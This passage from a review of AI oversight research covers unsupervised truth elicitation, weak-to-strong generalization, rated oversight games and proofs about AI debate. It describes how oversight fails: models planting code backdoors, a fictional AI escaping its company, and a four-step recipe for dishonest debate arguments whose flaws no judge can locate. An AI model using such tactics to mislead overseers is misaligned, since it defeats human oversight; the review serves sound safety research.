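$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would achieve that, so the other term increases with the smaller probability. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe gives one statement a probability near one and the other a probability near zero, and computing it requires no correct answers.

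Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to decide without one in principle.

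Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize the loss, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features of a model would be as consistent as truth. For example, a property $h$ could equal 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If $p_i^+=h(q_i)$ and $p_i^-=1-h(q_i)$, the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum.

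The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so the team ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's.

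### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by demanding more of the labels. In their method, internal coherence maximization, a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the method tries to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

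Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that a pretrained model (trained only to predict text) assigns to a label after seeing the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. The four claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, but only four of these make exactly one claim in each pair true. Two of those four label good conduct as more harmless in one pair and bad conduct as more harmless in the other, so neither pair helps to predict the other. The remaining two are consistent across both pairs, and the model's understanding of "harmless" leads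 it to prefer the one in which honesty and correct code are more harmless.

A thousand examples have far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
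4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely for larger falls and later in the search.
5. It returns to step 2 until it has used up a set number of rounds.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and tested them on new examples.

| Task | Trained on coherent labels | Trained on reference labels | Contrast-consistent search |
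|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label each) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The blog task comes closest to a case where nobody can mark the answers. Each question paired a post by a man with a post by a woman, and five human annotators identified the man's post only 60% of the time. The task shows that coherence can recover answers that human judges miss, but the researchers could measure the method's accuracy only because they had an independent record, the bloggers' own reports of their gender.

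Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They asked which of two poems was better and counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. The method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how the model judges poems. The method can only recover concepts that are already salient, meaning prominent in the model's representation of the task.

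In a larger trial, the team used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so this trial is weaker evidence of correctness than the blog task.

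Even labels good enough for training can make a misleading answer key. Suppose 91% of the labels in a key are right. An overseer that agrees with every label would score 100%, while a perfect overseer would score 91%. This could easily matter in practice, because the key's mistakes are probably not random. When Wen and colleagues gave models labels that were equally accurate but had random errors, the models performed substantially worse. They suspect the coherent labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, an overseer built on a similar model may well make the same mistakes as the key and get credit for them.

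### Many systems can be coherent

Philosophers have long debated coherentism, the view that beliefs can be justified by how well they fit together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis proposed that a set of claims is coherent if each claim is more probable when all the others are assumed true. For example, the claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum the next day support one another. Lewis's definition is close to the requirement that a model be able to predict each label from the others.

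Erik Olsson describes two classic objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2025). The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. A story in which John was at home, had lent out his gun and had just sold his car is also coherent. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem makes this objection precise for contrast-consistent search, since true labels and arbitrary ones can have the same loss.

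Coherentists usually respond by giving some beliefs, such as observations, a little credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make a similar reply on behalf of language models. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set:

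$$\chi=\log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

Under this definition, two sets of answers can differ greatly in coherence even if neither contains a contradiction. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it should score low because it conflicts with much of what the model learned in training. On this view, training text connects a pretrained model to the world much as observations connect a person to it, so the model is not an arbitrary system.

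Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that coherence can be a sign of truth. They had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions. It rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it scored them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. It is unclear whether this method would also expose unintentional mistakes or a model trained to deceive.

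Their theory requires the correct set of answers to be more probable under the model than a typical set the model would produce. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. No one can check this condition directly without the correct answers. The guarantee they prove also assumes that some labelled examples are available, and they offer only a conjecture for optimising coherence alone.

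Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that coherence can favour something unrelated to truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, using the other answers as context. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until they described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose a setup in which the effect was especially clear.

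### Stress tests of unsupervised elicitation

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages and tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

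They compared plain prompting, contrast-consistent search, and probes that follow the direction in which activations for opposing statements differ most. In place of internal coherence maximization, they used bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels as a guide for labelling them again. Earlier work had found that this was about as accurate and needed much less compute.

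The comparison also included an existing method that does use correct answers, but only on an easy task. It trains a probe to decide which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the probe will also work on harder questions.

The team then tried two possible remedies. One combined this easy-task training with unsupervised methods, for instance by training a single probe on both. The other, ensembling, combined many probes in the hope that some of them track truth. Some methods used both remedies.

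#### Features more salient than truth

In one test, models had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

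Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated and whose political leaning was unrelated to their accuracy. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except some ensembles gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

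#### Unbalanced data

When failures are rare, most of the examples available for training a detector are good ones. Canavan and colleagues tested detection methods in this situation, using sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on comparing numbers. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

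On the mathematics problems, probes trained without labels did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, because subtracting the average activations should remove information about truth in both cases.

#### Questions with no determinate answer

The team also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the politics. They calculated what share of the total variance in the scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% if both kinds of claim had the same spread and average, and close to 100% if only the mathematics received confident scores. No unsupervised or easy-task method reached 60%, although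 some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The test is rather artificial, and some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics.

#### What the results mean for the reply

The stress tests support part of Qiu and colleagues' reply. Pretraining seems to make some coherent labellings much more attractive than others, since changes of tense barely mattered. But a professor's opinion and a statement's political leaning mattered a lot, and models also learn about both from human writing. Pretraining may rule out arbitrary belief systems and still leave several that real people hold. Farquhar and colleagues predicted this difficulty in 2023, when they expected capable models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth.

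The remedies helped in some tests, but none worked reliably. Truth might be more salient in stronger models, and internal coherence maximization came closer to matching the performance of training on correct answers with a 70-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. Testing the method on current models with the same datasets would show whether truth is salient enough in them to outweigh the competing features.

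### Why failures would be silent

In all these experiments, researchers discovered the failures by comparing the labels with correct answers. Without those answers, the method's own score might not reveal a failure, because a probe that had learned Alice's opinion could have as low a loss as one that had learned the truth.

Repeating the search from different random starting points may not reveal the error either. In the banana-and-shed experiment, contrast-consistent probes with different starting points learned different features, so a researcher could have noticed that something was wrong. But when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the probes consistently learned that opinion.

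Testing the method on questions with known answers would catch some failures, but it could miss the most worrying possibility, that the method has learned to label claims by whether a well-informed person would believe them. Such a method would do very well wherever experts are right, including on the test questions, and go wrong only where experts are mistaken.

Decisions about how to run the method can also depend on the missing answers. Qiu and colleagues used coherence to improve a small model's answers to school mathematics problems over 40 rounds. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9%. Part of that difference is luck, since the best of 40 noisy results will tend to be high by chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early if accuracy starts to decline, but detecting a decline requires measuring accuracy, which requires the right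 answers.

Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method were inadequate, people might not find out until it failed catastrophically. They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the expected difficulties, but acknowledge that real tasks may have difficulties nobody has foreseen.

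## Measuring oversight on weaker models and extrapolating

Researchers can avoid such silent failures by studying a smaller version of the problem, where they know the answers. They have a weak AI model oversee a stronger one on a task with an answer key, and hide the key from both. The weak model is in roughly the same position as a person overseeing a superhuman system, but researchers can score its verdicts. By testing many pairs of models, they can see how oversight changes as the capability gap grows, and then project the trend to gaps they cannot test.

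Sandwiching rests on a similar idea, but it needs non-experts and experts for every task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that model-only experiments work with any pair of models and any task of interest, and are quick because they involve no people. But researchers have to assume that weak models fail at oversight in much the same way as people do.

Experimenters create the gap between judge and debaters in different ways. Michael and colleagues hid a story from the judge, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses debaters that outperform the judges on standard benchmarks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that part of the benefit comes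 from supplying missing evidence. A trend measured with hidden texts may therefore poorly predict how a judge performs when it can read everything but cannot follow the argument.

### Performance gap recovered

Collin Burns, who had also led the work on contrast-consistent search, ran the 2023 experiments with colleagues at OpenAI. Their weak model supervised the strong one by labelling its training data:

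1. They trained a small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy, the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled new examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those labels and measured its accuracy, the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from weak performance to ceiling that the large model covers despite its flawed labels:

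$$PGR=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the gap recovered is 15/30, or one half. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the flawed labels.

Measuring any of the three accuracies requires ground truth, and measuring the ceiling requires enough of it to train a model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Guessing the ceiling is no substitute, because the gap recovered depends on the guess. In the example, it would be 0.75 with a ceiling of 80% and 0.43 with a ceiling of 95%.

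The trends differed by task. On 22 language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap, often over half. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of it when the supervisor stayed the same. Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer is the task closest to how developers train assistants, and on it students usually recovered only about 10%. Extrapolating from the language tasks alone would have given the wrong trend for chess.

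A better training method could also change the results. One variant rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, so a team that could test only small models might have discarded it.

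Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, the strong models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, which may have made human-level ability easy to bring out, whereas pretraining data would contain no examples of superhuman knowledge. Second, future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than these models imitated a smaller model's.

### Scoring a protocol by what it rewards

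Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge that believed whatever a model said would be very accurate on easy questions, because current models usually answer them correctly, but it would provide no oversight.

Their benchmark instead measures how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the truth. The researchers tell a model to argue for the correct answer and, in a separate run, for a wrong one. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing the case for it, and $p_F$ the probability that it gives the wrong answer after hearing the case for that. The agent score difference is

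$$ASD=\ln p_T-\ln p_F.$$

If a judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, its score is the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities, about 0.29. A judge that believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so its score is zero.

In a trial on 100 school mathematics problems, Sudhir and colleagues used a version of this measure with a maximum of 2. Four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 after hearing a single one-sided argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so the judge was easier to mislead in that setting than when working alone.

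Sudhir and colleagues also looked at how the score changed as the arguing models became more persuasive. The score rose in all four forms of debate, which they take as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. But they had only one judge and five versions of the arguing model. For consultancy, the slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 depending on who spoke first and for how many turns, and they found no significant trend. The method also relies on models lying convincingly when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently.

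### Oversight as a game between rated players

Engels and colleagues went further and tried to predict how often oversight would succeed at a given capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. Fourteen models played, nearly all of them in both roles in every game, and received a separate rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the adversary's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

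$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated 200 points below its adversary, for example, wins 24% of the time.

To predict results for models that have not played, the team related these game ratings to a general rating $g$. They took it from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a curve with two plateaus:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

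Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general rating adds $\alpha$ points to its rating in the game. Above $g_2$, a higher general rating no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, the team used a statistical criterion to choose between a straight line and a curve with one or two plateaus.

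| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as models improve | Adversary's rating as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly the killer | Rises | Rises more slowly |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Rises | Flat |

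These trends may be misleading. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were no better at hiding a working backdoor, and won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. That source of improvement will run out once nearly all their backdoors work. In Wargames, models of all strengths used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not escape more often. A model trained to win, rather than just told to, might find better strategies.

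### Crossing a large gap in steps

Oversight gets harder as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grows, so Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, which divides this gap into several smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The process succeeds only if every step succeeds.

Their formula is simplest when one point of general rating is worth one point in both roles. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $A$ the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead in the game over an adversary with the same general rating. The chance that every step succeeds is

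$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the overseer's advantage is 400.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one is another chance to fail, so four steps work best here. If the overseer had no advantage, extra steps would only lower the chance of success, and a single step would succeed about 1% of the time.

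For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rate for Debate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, success falls close to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, according to the researchers' summary.

In the theory, a win for the overseer makes the stronger model fit to oversee the next one. That is plausible if the stronger model is trained on the overseer's verdicts. It is less plausible for Backdoor Code, where the overseer can win by catching the stronger model planting a backdoor, which is a good reason not to trust that model.

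Burns and colleagues tested a chain that did involve training, in which each model learned from labels produced by the next smaller one. On chess puzzles, this recovered more of the performance gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. It helped only a little on language tasks, and not at all at predicting people's preferences. Chess was the only task where the single step worked less well as the difference in model size grew, so the chain had little to improve on the others.

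### Projecting past the strongest model tested

The 14 models in the oversight games had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The published success rates for a 400-point gap therefore all rely on extending the fitted lines. Even if the weakest model were the first overseer, a system 400 points above it would be rated 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested.

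Small errors in the fit make a large difference at that distance. In the worked example with four steps, the chain succeeds 33% of the time if the overseer's advantage is 400 points. If the true advantage is 300, that falls to 17%, and if it is 500, it rises to 52%. The effect of an error in the slope grows as the line extends, so a slope that is too steep by 0.25 puts the rating 100 points too high after 400 points. The fits also used modest amounts of data, with 20 questions from each debate dataset and 50 wargames for each pair of models.

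#### Plateaus that no earlier point reveals

More data from the same models would narrow the uncertainty about the line, but it would not show where the trend stops being linear. Suppose that in the example, the overseer's rating stops rising 300 points above the starting level, while the adversary's keeps going up. Models within 274 points of the start would all lie on a straight line, and a good statistical criterion would correctly choose a straight-line fit. The third overseer would then be 100 points weaker than projected and the fourth 300 points weaker, which would lower the chance of the whole chain succeeding from 33% to 13%. If the adversary stopped improving instead, the chance would be higher than projected.

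Engels and colleagues include such breaks in their own curve, but in their estimates for the oversight games they assume that neither side reaches its upper plateau.

Simple scaling trends often fail on ordinary benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On others it got worse with scale, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that abilities that appear suddenly are hard to predict because performance looks the same at all smaller scales. A narrow range of models can also hide a real trend. On one reading task, Lourie and colleagues saw no trend in one study's models but did see one in another study's, which covered a wider range. None of these were oversight tasks, so the figure of 18 in 46 is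 a reason for caution, not an estimate of how often oversight trends will hold.

Some apparent failures of extrapolation come from careless experiments on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with as few as 4 million parameters. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors compound in extrapolation, and recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a model's behaviour changes with scale.

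Weak overseers may also need careful prompting. In one of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate improved a judge's score by 14.0 points with one prompt and by 7.3 with a simpler one. If weaker models depend more on the prompt, a trend across models could partly reflect how well the researchers prompted each one.

#### Whether a general rating is enough

Projecting from a general rating assumes that two pairs of models with the same ratings will give about the same result. Elasky and colleagues tested this kind of assumption with newer models in 2026. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, this form of debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the main prompt, on a score that averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions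 and on wrong ones. In the other two pairings, it made no detectable difference.

The size of the capability gap did not explain the split. In two of the programming pairings, the stronger model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, but debate added 14.0 points in one and 1.4 in the other. Debate helped more when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It does not directly contradict the earlier fits, which concern the judge's chance of winning and not the benefit of debate over consultancy. But it suggests measuring these specific abilities before trusting a projection based on general capability.

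*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports a less favourable trend than Backdoor Code. In the study, 15 models checked one another's answers to questions with known solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The weak model's mistakes often contradicted themselves, while the strong model's followed consistently from an early slip. A detection rate measured on one generation of models can therefore be far too high for the next, although the total number of wrong answers that get through need not rise, because strong models make fewer mistakes.

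Better checkers did not reliably make up for this either. Accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability on problems of medium difficulty but barely improved on hard ones. A team that extrapolated from the medium problems would overestimate how much a better checker helps on hard ones, where people most want oversight.

Other methods show better trends. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes of a model's internal activity to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers during training. At the strictest setting, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This is a far wider range of model sizes than in the oversight games, but the result depended on training the detector on similar data. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector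 trained this way flagged 1.9% of one model's honest answers, while detectors trained on other data flagged 43% to 67%, too many for reviewers to handle.

#### Errors across a chain

Each step in a chain of overseers must be far more reliable than any step these experiments measured. For a four-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.75% of the time, which requires a lead of about 1,040 points under the rating formula. Confirming that success rate directly would take roughly 1,200 games in a row without a failure.

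These calculations multiply the steps' success rates as if the steps were independent. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make the errors compound or partly cancel. If the same circumstances decided all four steps in the worked example, the chain would succeed as often as a single step, 76% of the time. But every overseer in the experiments started out trustworthy. In a real chain, each would have learned from the verdicts of an imperfect predecessor, so it might oversee less well than its general rating suggests. The same problem arises when each generation of models helps to assess the safety of the next.

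### Testing a projection before relying on it

Researchers can check a projection by fitting it to weaker models and recording a prediction before they test stronger ones. Lourie and colleagues did this for language modelling, fitting their scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and testing them at 268 million. Burns and colleagues similarly set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods.

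Researchers could now run such a test with the oversight games, because much stronger models have appeared since early 2025, when the team ran most of its experiments. They could have the new models play the same games and compare the results with the old trend lines. If the predictions held, that would be good evidence for projecting a little further, though there could still be a plateau just above the new models' level.

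It would also not test whether results carry over from tasks with an answer key to tasks without one. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because software could mark the solutions, and they describe the transfer to less clear-cut tasks as a hypothesis.

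## Replacing measurement with proofs about debate

If someone proves that a certain kind of debate rewards only right answers, the result applies to every question that meets the theorem's assumptions, including questions on which no experiment could score the judge because nobody knows the answer. It also applies to every capability gap the assumptions allow, so researchers don't have to extrapolate beyond the strongest model tested. They still have to show that the assumptions hold for real AI systems and real people.

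The proofs come from complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory that a problem needs grows with the length $n$ of the question. Polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, is usually manageable, while exponential growth, such as $2^n$, usually isn't. At $n=100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
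- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find a timetable that meets every constraint, but it is easy to check one.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, if both sides play perfectly, is one of them.

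### Unlimited debaters and a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and gave it debaters of unlimited ability, whom papers on debate usually call Alice and Bob. Without help, $H$ can decide problems in P. If Alice may show it evidence, it can decide problems in NP. If Bob may reply and the two then take turns, the answer to a question $q$ is "yes" exactly when

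$$\exists a_1\,\forall b_1\,\exists a_2\,\forall b_2\cdots\;H(q,a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, Alice can make an opening statement $a_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($b_1$), she can answer with a further statement $a_2$, and so on until the judge finds in her favour. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, some judge of this limited kind can decide it if the debate has polynomially many turns and both sides play perfectly.

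One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, Bob points to the upper half, which contains ten. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about seven rounds she is defending a false statement about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so the method also works for ranges far too large to search.

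The judge needs to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its value and two for its inputs. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question, is enough for every problem in PSPACE and for a slightly larger class that allows some fixed extra information for each question length.

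But the general result again assumes all-powerful debaters. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies because they did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, even though neither could find the faulty step. Such obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate when the debaters have limited ability.

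Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime but which nobody has publicly factored. The honest debater runs a reliable test, which shows that the number has smaller factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of the two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which would have made substantial progress toward factoring RSA-2048. Splitting each claim into smaller ranges leads to the same problem.

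The judge might see through this particular trick, because factoring is famously hard and checking the proof of a primality test is not. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about as likely as not to be true if your answer is wrong.
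3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat this many times.

A debater who does this either defends something true or has a set of plausible falsehoods that imply a false answer. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long, correct argument.

Random checking does not solve the problem unless the argument is short or contains many flaws. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks one random step per debate finds it, on average, once in 1,000 debates. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters of limited ability can establish only what their own computing resources could verify. They thought many important decisions do not have arguments short or robust enough for this. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a conclusion, even if the expert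 cannot write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob goes through the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge examines only that one. Bob never has to solve a problem harder than checking a step, so an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. To train a model to draft legal contracts, for instance, developers could show a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

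The paper also explains why the theory needs two debaters. Classical results about a single powerful prover convincing a weak checker require an exact description of the problem, such as the code of a program. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so the theorems treat it as a black box, called the judgement oracle, and assume its answers are correct. The main single-prover theorems fail when a computation can consult a black box, but competition between two provers can make up for this.

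During training, the debaters predict what a person would say about each step, and people judge only the steps that need a verdict. After training, no person takes part in the debate, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The authors also formalized in Lean their main theorem for judges whose answers vary at random. This rules out an error in the proof, but it can't confirm that people behave like the oracle in the proof.

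The drawback is that Alice must write out her argument in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version another AI system can judge is short. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. A recursive debate, which goes into detail only where the debaters disagree, takes much less work, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

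### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Bob, the estimator, now judges how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states a probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice gets a small bonus if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's probability.
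2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims that settle it by an agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true".
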